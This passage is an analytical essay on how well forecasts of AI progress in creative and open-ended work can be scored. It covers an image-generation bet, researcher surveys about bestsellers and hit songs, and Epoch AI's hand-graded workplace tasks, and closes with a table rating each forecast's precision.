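The two agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

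Three months later, Alexander announced that he had already won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Google didn't allow pictures of people, so the prompts had used robots instead. Many readers objected that some details were still wrong. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked its labellers, who sided with the objectors. Alexander then agreed to wait for the full three years. In July 2025 he announced that he had won, using pictures from GPT-4o's image generator, and Gwern agreed.

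The bet's terms were easier to meet than they look. A model that gets one picture in 20 right has about a 32% chance of meeting them, and one that gets one in five right has a 99% chance. A model could therefore fail on most pictures and still meet the terms, and a modest improvement in accuracy per picture was enough to turn an unlikely success into a nearly certain one.

Alexander made the bet to support the view that larger models would overcome such mistakes without any new kind of machine. His win confirms the forecast but only weakly supports the reason for it, because GPT-4o's image generator differed from the 2022 systems in design as well as size. The bet also required almost no judgment of taste. The judge had to decide factual questions, such as whether the fox was wearing lipstick, rather than how appealing the pictures were, yet people still disagreed about the first set.

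### Bestsellers and hit songs

Surveys have asked AI researchers when AI will be capable of more ambitious creative work. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049, and of composing a song good enough for the American Top 40 by about 2027. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician.

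None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to say that any of the forecasts was too optimistic. An early success could show that one was too cautious, but agreeing on what counts would be difficult. Forecasters were asked whether a work would be good enough for the charts, but a good enough novel may sell only 200 copies because nobody has heard of it, and a famous author's name could sell a bad one. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", a song by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. Few people buy downloads any more, so a song can lead that chart with sales far too low for the main Top 40. A person may also have written part of "Walk My Walk".

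The evidence on books is less direct, because a fine-tuned GPT-4o beat trained writers at imitating well-known authors only in short excerpts.

Even after the dates pass, we will learn little about the forecasters from a single milestone. A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Judging the surveys requires many milestones. If the researchers were well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before their median dates.

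### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Two of the three methods use one or a few numbers to represent a model's general ability. A recent test by Epoch AI shows how much such numbers can leave out. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the group gave models tasks that its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and people graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. These tasks are closer to creative work than most benchmarks are, because there are many acceptable charts and research plans, and a grader has to judge how good each one is.

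In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) writes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the group tested both models' successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The two newer models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, but on the hand-graded tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task.

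A forecaster who knew only the index would have had to predict the same work score for both models. Even with a perfect forecast of the index, the best guess, halfway between the two scores, would have missed each by 8.5 points. That is about the typical error in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest. An error of that size is tolerable in a rough forecast but far too large for predicting which model will do better.

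The index may also be a misleading measure of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above GPT-6 Astra on it, yet both scored about 65% on Epoch's tasks. This is only weak evidence that a model can rank higher on the index without doing better on those tasks, because Epoch may have changed some of them or graded them slightly differently in November.

Hong reports weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks would mostly miss. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to use human graders.

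In February 2026, as part of Epoch's work test, researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them. He predicted that by the end of the decade it would no longer fail at all of them. The tasks are fixed and people grade the results, so his prediction will be easier to check than most.

### Which forecasts could be scored?

A forecast about open-ended work can be checked afterwards only if it names the models, the task, the judges, the date, and a number or clear threshold. Few of these forecasts named all of them.

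| Forecast | Precise enough to score? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agent on SWE-bench Verified | Yes | About 5 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple agent on SWE-bench Verified | Mostly, since "simple" agents differ | About 20 points too low |
| Alexander's bet on pictures | Yes, with a judge | Won |
| Labenz's 75-point lead for GPT-4.5 | Roughly, since he gave it as a theoretical sum | First place, but tied |
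| Karpathy's expectation of better creative work | Direction only | Testers and Arena agreed, his poll didn't |
| Surveys on bestsellers and hit songs | Only as part of a large set | Not yet due |
| The Direct Approach's limit on compute | No, until someone measures how slowly people detect a model | None |

The forecasts with the best results had answers that a program or a careful observer could check, such as whether software passes its tests or whether a fox in an image is wearing lipstick. Labenz's calculation is the only forecast in the table that numerically predicted how much people would prefer a new model, and it covered every kind of request on Arena. Nobody seems to have published, before a model's release, a numerical forecast of how often readers would prefer its fiction.
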